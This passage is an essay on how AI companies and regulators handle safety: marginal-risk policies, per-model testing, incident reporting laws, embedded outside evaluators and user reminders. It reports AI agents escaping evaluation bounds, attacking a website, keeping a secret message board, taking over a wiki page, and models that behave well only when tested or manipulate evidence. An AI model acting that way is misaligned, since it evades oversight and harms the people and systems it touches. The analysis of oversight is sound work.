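The argument is much weaker for models that might escape human control, because each one is a separate source of danger, and a dangerous model at one company doesn't make another company's model safer. If two companies each run a model with an independent 2 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 4 per cent.

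OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of marginal risk. OpenAI will weaken its safeguards only if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. If every company followed that last condition, they couldn't keep weakening their safeguards below one another's. But one company that ignored it could set a low standard for everyone else.

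Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk. When the argument that a model adds little risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This at least makes it harder for the baseline to shift unnoticed.

A fixed baseline is a more direct remedy. To measure how much a model helps novices make biological weapons, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 as the baseline for one of its thresholds. Under these rules, a model doesn't look safer just because last year's model was nearly as dangerous. OpenAI's protection is only partial, though, because its safety advisers also consider the changing risk from other companies' models when they decide whether safeguards are sufficient.

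### Fresh evidence for each model

Barkett and colleagues want companies to treat past releases as "precedent rather than proof", so that each new generation needs its own evidence of safety. They also want companies to have evidence of safety before each stage of a release, rather than go ahead unless someone proves the model is dangerous. Both proposals address the premise that people carry their calm over from one model to its successor.

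One way to set precautions for a new model is to test it directly, as OpenAI did with Astra. The company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the original evaluation, running without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. Astra never did, so judging it by Sol's conduct would have overstated the risk. Sol's ordinary record with customers would also have been misleading, because it gave too little reason to worry about Sol itself.

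A result of zero is stronger evidence when it comes from more tests. If there were 100 independent tests, the rule of three would put the upper bound on Astra's rate at 3 per cent. OpenAI also built the test around a failure it already knew about, so a good score provides little evidence about new kinds of failure. Barkett and colleagues recommend a *pre-mortem* for this problem. Before a release, staff imagine that it has led to disaster and write down the decisions that could have caused it.

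Large laboratory trials of a model's risks take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic says its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, though, and a large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported to find out gave ambiguous results.

A more capable model might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Under Anthropic's policy, anyone assessing a model that could automate AI research must consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Every model still needs testing, but testing doesn't remove the problem of the treacherous turn, because a new test can give the same false reassurance as a past record of good behaviour.

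### Reporting incidents and near misses

Companies learn more from near misses if they share them, but each has reasons not to. A company that publishes its incidents can look worse than one that doesn't, as Anthropic could in METR's collection of incidents.

Aviation addressed a similar problem with no-fault reporting. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to report their mistakes and close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and removes names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't punish people for accidental violations they report promptly. Barkett and colleagues propose a similar system for AI.

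Such a system could reach people like the OpenAI staff who first saw their agents' secret message board. However, anonymity works better among many thousands of pilots than among the staff of a handful of leading AI companies. If a report described more than 1,000 agents attacking a website, most readers in the industry could guess its source. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, and people may stop reporting faults that have become familiar, as NASA staff apparently did before both shuttle disasters.

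Anthropic has an internal system with some of these features. Staff can anonymously report breaches of its safety policy to any of several recipients, at least one of whom doesn't answer to the executive in charge of the policy. The board receives quarterly updates, and the company promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting. This system may help staff get bad news past a manager, but it doesn't help other companies learn from that news.

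California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most of the incidents the law covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

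The law therefore covers disasters better than near misses. The Hugging Face incident injured nobody and took place during an evaluation, so it isn't clear that SB 53 required a report. OpenAI has since asked California to make companies monitor their models for serious incidents during training and evaluation too.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. A serious cybersecurity breach can count as an incident even if it injures nobody, which makes these rules more useful for spotting problems early.

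Smaller events can still escape notice. In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, and that the company had failed to disclose it. An event like this may do too little harm to trigger a legal duty to disclose it, but knowing about it helps people judge whether the July incident was isolated. A law that covered such cases would have to define them by what the model did, such as acting outside its permitted systems, rather than by how much damage followed.

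### Outsiders inside the companies

Outside assessors may notice things that staff have come to accept. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI's agreements, announced in November, cover METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope.

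These arrangements address structural secrecy more directly than publishing test results does. An assessor who can read internal messages might discover that one team knows about odd behaviour and another doesn't. The investigators who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident had no mandate to look for such gaps between teams.

People who work inside a company for months can also get used to its habits. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Anthropic's criteria for the outside reviewers of its risk reports are meant to limit such loyalty. For example, a reviewer cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or share a home with anyone who works there.

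Barkett and colleagues think oversight should go further, with evaluators whose access and funding don't depend on the companies they evaluate. They point to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of both the aviation industry and its regulator. The new assessors get their access by agreement with the companies. They had been in place for only weeks by December 2026, so it is too early to say whether they have prevented anything.

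### What reliable organisations do

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. The researchers called these *high-reliability organisations*. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe described what these organisations have in common in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). Their staff pay close attention to small failures, distrust simple explanations, and let the person who knows most make the decision in an emergency, whatever their rank.

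In one well-known example, a sailor on an aircraft carrier reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The commander sent all airborne aircraft to land elsewhere while the crew looked for it. The next day, the ship held a ceremony to commend the sailor. At OpenAI in June 2026, by contrast, staff let the evaluation continue after an alert.

These findings are encouraging because they suggest that an organisation can stay vigilant through years without a disaster. But the researchers chose organisations with good records and then looked for the causes, so their work has the same weakness as inquiries that start from an accident. Other organisations with the same habits may have had accidents, and some with good records may just have been lucky.

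Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies are too complex, and their parts too closely linked, for good management to prevent every accident. Scott Sagan tested this theory against the more optimistic view of well-managed organizations in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons. The weapons had an excellent safety record, but Sagan found many close calls, some caused by the safety measures themselves. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear on a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. This set off the wrong alarm at a base in Wisconsin, signalling that war had begun, and pilots were preparing to take off in nuclear-armed planes when an officer stopped them.

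Sagan also found that officials often had reasons to hide or play down such incidents, which made it harder to learn from them. This is a serious objection to copying reliable organisations without also changing who receives the reports. Unlike an AI company, a navy can also repeat the same aircraft carrier drills for years with equipment it understands well, and it can briefly stop flying without losing customers to a rival.

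The study of NASA's uncrewed missions suggested that leaders can still influence what people notice. In laboratory experiments, some of the same researchers also found that safety messages helped people recognise near misses. Participants read such a message shortly before making a decision, though, so the result doesn't show how long the effect lasts. A slogan that staff see every morning could become as easy to ignore as any other repeated warning.

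### Reminders for users

The simplest measure for users is a reminder when they need to be careful. Changing the look of phone warnings helped students keep rejecting risky apps, and developers could vary an AI agent's permission requests in the same way. Developers could also have the agent ask for permission less often, only before actions that the user can't undo.

In *Safety Nudges* (2026), Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues tested reminders with 45 frequent chatbot users. They built a browser extension that sends each exchange to a second AI model, normally from a different company. The second model looks for 14 kinds of problem, including invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. A small label then appears under the chatbot's answer, and the user can click it for an explanation. The extension never blocks an answer or forces the user to respond.

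After two weeks, nearly all participants reported being more aware of the possible harms of AI, and one said that chatbots "may be inaccurate more often than I had previously thought". But this didn't necessarily lead to discernible changes in behaviour.

The extension may itself create some complacency. Its label appears after every exchange it checks, even when the second model finds nothing wrong, so users could soon stop looking at it. They might also take a label that reports no problems as proof that an answer is correct, although the second model can make mistakes. Elangovan and colleagues knew that repeated warnings cause habituation, and kept theirs unobtrusive so that people would tolerate them.

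Developers could also make reminders harder to ignore, as Uber did with its camera alerts after the Tempe crash. For example, an AI agent could refuse to delete a shared file until the user had opened it or typed its name. Frequent checks would annoy people, and some would learn to complete them without thinking. But unlike a label at the bottom of the screen, a check would require even a calm user to act.
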